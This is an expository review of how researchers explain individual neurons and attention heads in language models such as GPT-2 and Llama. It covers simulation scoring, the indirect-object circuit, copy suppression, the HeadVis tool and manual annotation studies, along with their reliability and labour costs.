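# Human and automated explanations of neurons and attention heads in language models: quality, labour and cost

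## Neurons, attention heads and what an explanation of one claims

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training sets the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, but nobody writes down what each part of the model is for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. In one branch of the field, a researcher picks a single small unit of the model, looks at when it is active, and writes a short description of it, such as "technical terms related to reinforcement learning". For years people wrote these descriptions by hand. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to write one for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model.

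Such a sentence is an explanation (some authors prefer "description" or "label"). The person or program that writes it is the explainer, and the model under study is the subject model. Comparing human explainers with automated ones, or estimating the cost of explaining a whole model, requires first defining the units and what an explanation of one claims.

### The parts of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a "residual stream" at each token's position. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. A layer consists of an attention part followed by an MLP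 (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer). After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, puts each number in that list through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the outcome by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. A neuron is one entry in the long middle list. In GPT-2, neuron $j$ computes

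$$a_j = \text{GELU}(w_j \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the (normalised) stream vector, $w_j$ holds the neuron's input weights, and GELU is a curve that leaves large positive numbers almost alone and flattens strongly negative ones to about zero. The number $a_j$ is the neuron's activation at that token. The neuron then adds $a_j$ times its own output vector to the stream. The output vector is the same for every text, so all that varies from token to token is one number.

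One reason to use neurons as the units is that the MLP's non-linear function acts on each entry separately, so rotating the coordinates there would change the result. The dataset release *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* gives this as its reason for starting with neurons. In the residual stream, by contrast, Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the coordinates, and rotate the surrounding matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour. No single coordinate of the stream is therefore special.

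In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model, each neuron's activation is the product of two terms and can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) show a neuron from the chat version of this model. The excerpts with its most positive activations mention the east coast or the eastern Sierra, while those with its most negative activations concern Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. The researchers gave every neuron two explanations, one for each direction.

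Attention heads do a different job: they move information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads working side by side. For every token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and all the earlier ones, and the weights add up to 1. The table of these weights for a whole text is the head's attention pattern. The head extracts a vector from each token, mixes the vectors in the proportions that the pattern gives, and adds the mixture to the stream at the current token. In symbols, the output at token $i$ is

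$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

with $A_{ij}$ the weight that token $i$ puts on token $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ the matrices that extract and write the information. Two further matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine the pattern $A$.

### Counting the units

The number of neurons in a model is the number of layers multiplied by the width of the MLP's middle list, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). The number of heads is the number of layers multiplied by the heads per layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons in each, according to *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025). For GPT-2 XL, *MARS-M* (2025) lists 48 layers, 25 heads per layer and a stream 1,600 numbers wide. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which gives GPT-2 XL 6,400 neurons per layer. The Llama figures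 come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons | Heads per layer | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 | 12 | 144 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 6,400 | 307,200 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 | 64 | 5,120 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 126 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 | 128 | 16,128 |

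These models have far fewer attention heads than neurons. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL both have 256 neurons for every head, and Llama-3.1-8B has 448. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.5 times as many neurons as GPT-2 XL but fewer heads. One person could conceivably look at every head of GPT-2 small, but it is hard to imagine one person looking at all its neurons, let alone at 917,504 explanations, the total for Llama-3.1-8B if each neuron gets two.

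A head also has many more weights than a neuron. In GPT-2 small, a neuron has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, or 1,536 in all. A head has four matrices of 768 by 64, or 196,608 weights, which is 128 times as many. Covering all the heads would take fewer explanations than covering all the neurons, but there is no reason to expect an explanation of a head to be as short or as quick to write as an explanation of a neuron.

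### Top-activating examples and neurons with several meanings

Researchers usually explain a neuron from its top-activating examples. They run a large collection of text through the subject model, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the excerpts that contain the highest values. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that the collection in the OpenAI work held 50,000 texts and that the explainer drew on the top 20. The method needs few resources and is often revealing, but it leaves out all lower activations. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on a neuron's weaker activations, which their explanations might not describe.

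The excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly often have no single thing in common, which makes the neuron harder to explain. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) includes a GPT-2 XL neuron, number 3815 in layer 47, that is active on quantities and time periods, on personal experiences or opinions, and on indefinite articles. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The common account of them is superposition, in which a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so it encodes each concept as a combination of neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that the practice of writing a single description per neuron produces explanations too general to identify what the neuron is active on.

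*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines polysemanticity by how things appear "from a human perspective", and allows that a network may have coherent concepts for which people have no natural description. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things could therefore, in principle, have a single meaning that nobody has a word for.

Many researchers have responded by changing the unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of directions, with only a few in use at any one token. For an activation vector $\phi(x)$ it computes

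$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W(\phi(x) - b_d) + b_e)_i, \qquad \hat{\phi}(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^m f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $W$, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned weights, and $\hat{\phi}(x)$ is the reconstruction, which training pushes towards the original. Each direction $d_i$ is an SAE feature, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly it is present. People explain features from top-activating examples, just as they do neurons.

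Features seem easier to explain than neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which first appeared in 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons from the same model and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. When they inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts.

That does not settle the choice of unit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden polysemanticity among SAE features too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that, in one SAE with 262,144 features, 4.39% of the features each closely matched a single neuron and together accounted for 19.2% of all feature activity. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers should study neurons as fully as they can before turning to SAEs, since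 work on circuits (sets of units that together carry out a task) has rarely used neurons as a baseline and nobody knows how much SAEs add. A model's architecture fixes its number of neurons, so explaining all of them is a definite amount of work, whereas the work of explaining every SAE feature varies because whoever trains the SAE chooses how many there are.

### Three things an explanation can claim

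Suppose a neuron's activation peaks on a full stop in each of its top-activating examples, and the explainer writes "full stops". OpenAI's researchers used a similar neuron to show how much such a phrase leaves unspecified.

Read narrowly, the explanation is an input claim, namely that the neuron is active on full stops and inactive elsewhere. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) makes such a claim testable by treating an explanation as picking out a set of strings. The claim is true if, for every string in a test set, the neuron's activation is above zero exactly when the string belongs to the explanation's set. A single test string makes it false if the string is in that set and the neuron is inactive, or outside it and the neuron is active. The wording can still leave the set unclear, as in the paper's example "years between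 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003.

An effect claim describes what the neuron does to the model's output. The full-stop neuron might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help to keep count of sentences. Both possibilities fit the same top-activating examples, so telling them apart requires intervening on the neuron. Huang and colleagues run the model on a prompt such as "The year after Y is", which it completes correctly, with two different years. They then insert the neuron's activation from one run into the other. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to match. A neuron can pass the input test and fail this one, in which case its activation contains information about years but the model's answer does not depend on it.

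A mechanism claim also covers which weights and earlier units make the unit active where it is, and how its output reaches the prediction. The OpenAI researchers did not attempt this for their neurons, and they acknowledged that an explanation that describes only a correlation may do very poorly on texts unlike those it came from. For example, a neuron might be active on full stops because it detects the token itself, or because earlier layers have detected that a sentence is ending. The two accounts predict the same activations on ordinary prose but different ones on "e.g." or a list of web domains.

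### Why a head needs a different account

Ranking excerpts by activation does not carry over directly from neurons to attention heads, because a head has no single number per token. On a text of 100 tokens, a neuron yields 100 activations, while a head's attention pattern has 5,050 weights, one for every pair of a token with itself or an earlier token. The pattern also shows only where the head reads from, which Elhage and colleagues stress is separable from what it copies. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ govern the reading, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ govern the copying.

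Small one-layer models show how separate a head's reading and copying sides are. For example, a head may make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The reading side links both "in" and "at" back to "keep", and the copying side uses "keep" to make both "mind" and "bay" more likely. Neither side can represent the pairing of "in" with "mind", so the same head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such errors in their models, and an explainer who looked only at the attention pattern could not predict them.

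A usable explanation of a head therefore has to say which tokens it attends to and what it copies from them, and many published explanations cover only one of these. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), for instance, describes each head by a short program that reproduces its attention pattern but doesn't show what the head copies. Automated work on heads is also scarce. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) tabulates 16 studies, of which two describe attention heads.

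### The simulation score

Most automated work on neurons grades an explanation by how well it predicts activations. A simulator, usually another language model, receives the explanation and a text that the explainer has not seen, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted values $s_t$ and the real values $a_t$ over all the tokens:

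$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and a score of 0 means that the two have no linear relation.

Suppose five tokens have real activations of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 4, and predicted activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6. Both lists average 2.8. The products of the deviations from that average sum to 64.8, and the squared deviations sum to 76.8 for the real values and 60.8 for the predicted ones. The correlation is 64.8 divided by the square root of 76.8 × 60.8, or about 0.95.

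Because correlation ignores scale, halving all the predictions leaves the score at 0.95. Predicting 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 misses the weaker activation entirely but still scores 0.92. A false alarm lowers the score more, with 0, 0, 10, 10, 4 scoring 0.55. Scores for explanations of real neurons vary widely. For one neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Choi and colleagues show five candidate explanations. The one about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while one about stability and reliability scored 0.08.

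Scoring can penalise an explanation for false alarms only if the test texts include words that trigger them. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's scoring used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a half per cent chance that it appears in any of the five random excerpts, so an explanation that is wrong about half of what it names will nearly always get a perfect score. Feldhus and Kopf also worry that a high score may partly reflect the simulator's own skill at guessing patterns.

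Even a perfect simulation score supports only an input claim. The score measures how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activations and doesn't include the neuron's effect on the output. Setting the neuron's output weights to zero would remove its influence on what the model writes but leave its activations, and therefore its score, unchanged.

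## Attention heads explained by hand

Much of the writing on single attention heads concerns GPT-2 small, and a good deal of it goes back to one sentence: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), five researchers tried to work out which heads produce that answer and what each contributes. They called the task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Researchers still use it as a test case, most recently in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

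Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how far the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

### From attention pattern to hypothesis

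A researcher who already has a head in view usually starts with its attention pattern. In the example, the model has to produce a name after the last token, "to", so the question is where the head reads from at that token. Three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, attend strongly to "Mary" there, with an average weight of 0.59 on the right name. (L9H6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.)

To find out what the head copies, the researcher projects its output onto the vocabulary. The model's final matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, holds one vector per token, and apart from a rescaling step a token's logit is the product of the residual stream with that token's vector. The same product with a single head's output,

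$$h \cdot W_U[\text{Mary}],$$

is roughly what that head alone adds to the logit of "Mary". Over 500 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the more one of the three heads attended to a name, the more it added to that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

Activation patching tests whether the model's answer depends on the head's output. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt but replaces the head's output with the output the same head gives on a contrasting prompt, as Huang and colleagues did with neurons. Here the contrasting prompts had the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and nothing indicated which was the answer. If the answer depends on information the head carries, the logit difference should fall.

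Plain patching mixes a head's direct effect on the answer with its effects through later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which sends the swapped output only along chosen routes, such as from the head to the logits without passing through any other head. They patched all 144 heads in turn before looking at attention patterns, because this was a good way to find the few heads worth examining. Swapping the output of L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 cut the logit difference sharply. Swapping the output of L10H7 or L11H10 increased it, which means that those two heads normally make the right answer less likely.

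A blunter test is to remove the head. Wang and colleagues did this with mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over the contrasting prompts from the same template. This keeps the part of the output that is the same across such sentences and removes the part that depends on the names. They preferred it to setting the output to zero because later layers may rely on the head's average output and because zeroing gave noisy results.

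When they removed all three heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over their function. A researcher who relied on removal alone would have concluded that the original three hardly mattered.

Wang and colleagues hypothesised that those three heads attend to names and copy whichever name they attend to, and called them Name Mover Heads. To test this outside the original behaviour, they took the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's $W_V$ and $W_O$, as though the head attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

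### The rest of the indirect-object circuit

Other heads cause the Name Movers to attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Wang and colleagues worked backwards to find them, patching the routes into the Name Movers' queries (the vectors from $W_Q$ that determine what a head attends to). They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend from the word "to" back to the second "John". When the researchers patched the contribution of these four heads, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John", so they called the four S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

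Heads one step earlier in the circuit detect the repetition. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first one. Earlier work had found that induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "A B" has occurred and "A" comes up again, the head attends to the old "B" and makes "B" more likely. In this circuit, though, their output seems to signal to the S-Inhibition Heads that "John" is a repeat and where it appeared before.

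The full account has 26 heads in seven classes. When Wang and colleagues removed everything else except the MLPs, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. This is weaker support for the full account than it seems, because a smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the two heads that reduce the logit difference, did as well or better. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of the 26 heads fell short by 0.46.

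A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether both change in the same way. They did when the heads were chosen at random. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two differing by 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect, so the circuit leaves out something the model can use.

The account did produce a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more errors when the other name is repeated too. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name, "John", above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

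They also list checks they had no time for, such as whether the weights of the Duplicate Token Heads implement a comparison between tokens. Nobody knew in what form the S-Inhibition Heads pass on the location of the first "John" until Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found SAE features suggesting that the heads pass on only whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

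They tested this by replacing the output of the two attention layers that contain the induction heads, at the second "John", with the output from altered prompts. This preserved 93% of the logit difference when the altered prompts had different names and filler text before and between the names, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". It preserved 43% when they changed only "and" to "alongside". So the original researchers were right that the heads pass on a location, but the kind of location was identified only two years later, with a new tool.

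### REMIX: more people on the same method

All five researchers on the indirect-object study worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood ran a month-long programme called REMIX to see whether a larger group could do such work in parallel. It planned for 30 to 50 participants, paid them, and required no experience in interpretability. Participants spent the first week reproducing known results, ending with some from the indirect-object study, and then worked in small groups.

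The groups were to pick a behaviour of a language model, probably GPT-2 small, work out a mechanism for it and test that mechanism with causal scrubbing, a systematic version of activation patching. A hypothesis about a mechanism implies that certain activations can be swapped between certain prompts without affecting the behaviour. Causal scrubbing involves making all those swaps and measuring how well the model still performs. Redwood Research noted that the method can reject a hypothesis but cannot confirm one. It can also fail to reject a wrong hypothesis if the swaps help the model on some inputs and hurt it on others, so that its average performance hardly changes.

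One result on record is the explanation in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) of how GPT-2 small, given a prompt saying that a war began in 1732, predicts a later year for its end. The paper credits REMIX with many of its ideas, techniques and collaborations. Redwood does not seem to have published a full list of what the participants explained.

REMIX was also designed to explain chosen behaviours rather than a whole model, so participants studied a head only if it contributed to one of those behaviours. People chose behaviours that looked easy, as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, a co-author of the indirect-object study, said when he announced the programme. He suspected that most of what a language model does is messier. Redwood's early attempts to explain how the model decides between "is" and "was" had found a huge number of small effects.

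### One head in depth: copy suppression

L10H7 was one of the two heads that made the right answer less likely in the Mary example. Wang and colleagues called it a Negative Name Mover and speculated that it helps the model to hedge. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied the same head on ordinary web text and found that its role is not limited to names.

For example, given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers make "love" a likely next word because it has just occurred. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love" because the model is predicting "love", and lowers the logit for "love". This leaves more probability for "war".

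They first examined text, sampling from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 affected most and checking three conditions. Before the head acted, the model had to rank a word from the context among its ten most likely continuations. That word also had to be one of the two that the head attended to most, and one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most. 80% of the sample met all three conditions.

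A sample of text can miss rare behaviour, so they also worked directly from the weights, which let them check all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. To test the output side, they calculated how L10H7 would change all the logits if it attended only to a given token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten that the head lowered most, and for 98.86% it was among the 5% lowered most.

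McDougall and colleagues claim that the head attends to whatever token the model is predicting. They gave the head a query that stood for the prediction of one token and calculated how strongly it would attend to every token in the vocabulary. In 95.72% of cases, the strongest match was the predicted token itself. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so the head might have been matching similar vectors. But when they replaced the prediction in the query with the token's representation as an input, the match was much weaker, which counts against that explanation.

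These calculations treat each position as if it held information about a single token, which is never quite true in a running model. The figure of 76.9% in the paper's abstract comes from a test on real text. McDougall and colleagues stripped L10H7 of everything except copy suppression. Wherever the head was acting, they let it read only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. From each token it could still read, they kept only the part of the output that lowered that same token's logit. They then compared the stripped head with a head whose direct effect on the output they had removed by mean ablation:

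$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{stripped}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after the change. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. For example, if removing the head produced an average divergence of 0.0100 and the stripped head produced 0.00231, the result would be 76.9%.

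The 76.9% figure is the share of the head's direct influence on the predictions that remains when the head can only do copy suppression, not the share of texts in which copy suppression occurs. Restricting only what the head reads left 95.2% of that influence, while restricting only what it writes left 81.1%. With both restrictions, 88.1% remained on the 1% of predictions where the head matters most.

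The test is lenient in one respect, because the stripped head keeps its real attention weights on the tokens it may still read. The score therefore does not show whether anyone could predict from the explanation how strongly the head will act. McDougall and colleagues say that they do not explain when the suppression happens or how strong it is.

Even so, evidence supports both the reading and the copying parts of this mechanism, and it explains part of why removing the Name Movers had so little effect. Without them the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress. Together, these two heads account for 39% of the compensation. L10H7 also suppresses the continuation of repeated random tokens, which contain no names, more than any other head in the model does, so the label "Negative Name Mover" is accurate for one task but too narrow for the head.

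Nobody seems to have published how many hours this work took. It drew on the summer 2023 round of MATS, a programme that trains and mentors new AI safety researchers, and the paper appeared that October with three joint main contributors. A fair guess is that explaining this one head, out of the model's 144, took a few people a few months.

### All 144 heads in brief

Rob Krzyzanowski, a participant in the winter 2023–24 round of MATS, inspected every attention head in GPT-2 small and wrote a short description of each, as part of the study by Kissane and colleagues.

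He did not read the attention patterns of each head from scratch but used SAE features. In each layer, the 12 heads produce 64 numbers apiece for every token. Kissane and colleagues joined these into one list of 768 and trained an SAE on it. Every feature direction $d_i$ then consists of 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. Head $k$'s share of feature $i$ is

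$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If all heads contributed equally, each would have a share of 0.083. The top feature for L7H9 has a share of 0.49, so that head contributes nearly half of it. For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the highest shares, looked at texts on which they were active, and wrote down what the features had in common.

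A typical entry is a phrase, such as "official titles" for L10H6. The entry for L8H1 describes the head as copying prepositions and lists ten of them. L10H4 handles separators such as the colon in a time and the hyphen in a phone number. The entry for L7H5 describes the head as highly polysemantic, but with some features that track family relationships. Many entries list two or three themes with no obvious connection.

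Some evidence suggests that the method works. Krzyzanowski mostly did not know which heads other people had studied, yet his descriptions matched theirs in several cases. He described L9H9, one of the Name Movers, as copying, usually of names, with some induction. He also identified two of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6. But some heads from the indirect-object circuit showed no sign of their role in it, perhaps because that role is a small part of what they do.

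The researchers presented the descriptions as rough heuristics that cover a head's most salient effects but probably not its whole role. They also said they had not spent much time on each head and had looked at its text examples fairly shallowly.

Their estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic is based on the same ten features per head. In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten features seemed related. The other 130, or 90.3%, had at least one feature that did not fit. Of those 130, eight had only one or two exceptions, and four divided clearly into two themes. The researchers say "at least" because a head with ten related features might also do something that those ten don't show.

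The estimate could also be too high. Whether features count as related depends on how general a description the annotator will accept. For example, all ten features of L5H10 make words that suit the current context more likely. Krzyzanowski counted the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts are unrelated, but the researchers acknowledge that it could be a single general "context" head.

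They confirmed the result for one head, L10H2, without SAEs. It had features for copying digits and for completing web addresses, so they built a set of prompts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing L10H2 did the most damage on both tasks. This is good evidence about L10H2, but the only evidence for the other 129 heads is one person's reading of ten features each.

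Compared with the account of L10H7, an entry such as the one for L8H1 is a first hypothesis. It claims that the head copies prepositions, but the researchers did not check this against the weights for every preposition, or measure how much of the head's effect would remain if it could only copy prepositions. They went further for two heads, L5H1 and L5H5. The entries for both pointed to induction, but the features for L5H1 tended to involve longer repeats, where several tokens in a row match an earlier passage.

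Kissane and colleagues then tested this on random token sequences. After a single-token match, L5H5 put about 0.7 of its attention on the expected token. L5H1 put less than 0.3 there, and rose above 0.7 only with longer matches. When they altered real passages containing a long match so that only one token still matched, L5H1's attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's stayed at 0.43. The survey entry was a useful starting point in this case.

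### HeadVis

People who study neurons have long been able to browse top-activating examples. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool from Anthropic that does something similar for attention heads. The researchers used it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and released a version that covers all the heads of Google's Gemma 3 1B.

The user looks for a head worth studying on a scatter plot with one point per head, and chooses what the axes show. One option is an induction score, which is the average attention a head gives, on ordinary text, to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Heads at the extremes of such a measure are often interpretable. The tool then shows texts on which the chosen head attends strongly, and the user can point at any token to see where the attention goes.

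The first example is a head that scores as an induction head but follows a looser rule. On a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction cannot explain this, because "gleam" has not occurred before. The tool can split a single attention weight into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. Here the top pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. As in ordinary induction, the head copied the token it attended to, making a line break more likely. It was matching the rhyme instead of the word, which a score that counts only literal repeats would not detect.

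Researchers had already published an explanation of a second head, which helps to measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. In HeadVis, the head also joined up long words that the tokenizer had split, and years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokenizer splits after the first digit. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that these three functions are unrelated.

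They add that a neuron always writes the same output vector, so later layers cannot use that neuron alone to distinguish its meanings. A head, by contrast, can write the result of each job in a different direction, so a list of separate jobs may be a good explanation of a polysemantic head.

Knowing what the head did was not enough to give them a rule for when it would attend. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a cut-off that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had suggested.

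A third head was harder to interpret. Its examples were full of places, people and teams, with no obvious relation between them. After trying sentences of their own, the researchers suspected that the head attends to the item that doesn't belong. They generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in a country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of these, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. Many examples from real text fit this explanation less well.

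In one of these examples, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended to an ordinary "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambia-related features at the position of that "a", which nobody could have worked out from the tokens alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

Luger and colleagues encourage others to spend a few hours with the tool, which they say is often enough to find a head that illustrates an open problem. Explaining the head can take far longer. Their remaining case study is a head that earlier work had linked to answering multiple-choice questions. It seems to help the model repeat relevant material from earlier in the text, and their best guess is that this is all it does. They have not been able to describe the behaviour precisely enough to check. With a clear description, they write, they or another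 model could test it against every example in the dataset.

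## Neurons explained by students and volunteers

People with little training can explain neurons more easily than attention heads, because they can start from a list of excerpts ranked by the neuron's activation and don't need weights or attention patterns. They read the excerpts, guess what the tokens with the highest activations have in common and write that down as a label. Then they look for counterexamples, which are either text that fits the label but doesn't activate the neuron or text that activates it but doesn't fit. They respond to each one by narrowing the label, widening it or adding a second meaning.

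Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, describe a case where this went badly. They studied unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, an older language model from Google. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those with the highest activations were about the meaning of various songs, including one by Johnny Cash. The natural first guess was that the unit responded to song titles. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones instead began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940", and a revised guess might be historical events. In a third collection, taken from novels, the top sentences described characters pulling a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat, which fitted neither guess.

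They never found a label that covered all three. Other units also showed multiple distinct patterns, with an average of 2.5 per unit across four collections of text.

This result may not fully apply to MLP neurons, because unit 221 is one coordinate of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence. Such coordinates have no special status, and annotators found patterns about as often for random directions (82%) as for single coordinates (80%). MLP neurons may do better, but relying on one collection is risky for them too, since the top examples depend on what the collection contains.

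The study also measured how often people see patterns that aren't there. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was top-activating or random. At least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, and both found one in four of them. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 per set for one to 1.6 for another.

### Graduate students and 160 neurons

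The best-known manual survey of MLP neurons is by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The model they studied had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten neurons per layer, or 160 of the 65,536 neurons (about one in 410).

For each neuron, they ran every sentence of the training data through the model and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. A prefix is a sentence cut off at the token where they measured the activation, so "I love dogs" yields "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Showing the text this way is sensible because the model reads from left to right, so the neuron cannot respond to anything after the cut.

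One graduate student in natural language processing annotated each neuron. The students had to find patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25 prefixes, describe each pattern, and classify it as "shallow" (a repeated word or phrase) or "semantic" (a recurring topic). They also had to mark which patterns each prefix contained.

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes contained at least one of the patterns, apparently depending on the layer.

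Geva and colleagues print the complete annotation for one neuron in layer 5. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end in "press", sometimes as a verb ("The player is able to press") and sometimes as a noun ("The company receives bad press"). The student recorded a shallow pattern, that the text ends with "press", and a semantic pattern about the press and news, which covered four prefixes. Three prefixes fitted neither pattern. Two of those end in "switched", but the instructions required a pattern to occur in at least three prefixes.

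Some of the student's choices are debatable. The student counted "Groening told the press" as news-related, but not "At the post-match press" or a prefix about staff who "told gaming press". A second reader would probably have assigned more than four prefixes to the news pattern.

Geva and colleagues chose the minimum of three because they thought a pattern was unlikely to recur that often in randomly drawn sentences. They did not test this, and the BERT study gives reason to doubt it. That study also required at least three examples, and its readers found patterns in random sets of only ten sentences. Chance is not a plausible explanation for 21 endings in "press", so the strong patterns are reliable. The average of 3.6 is less reliable because it includes patterns that may rest on only three of 25 prefixes, and because with one reader per neuron, we can't tell how much of the result depends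 on the neuron and how much on the reader.

The coverage figure measures how many of the top prefixes contain some pattern. This is not the same as accuracy, because a vague enough pattern would cover all of them. The students did not test their descriptions on new text, so the study does not show how often other sentences ending in "press" would fail to activate the layer 5 neuron.

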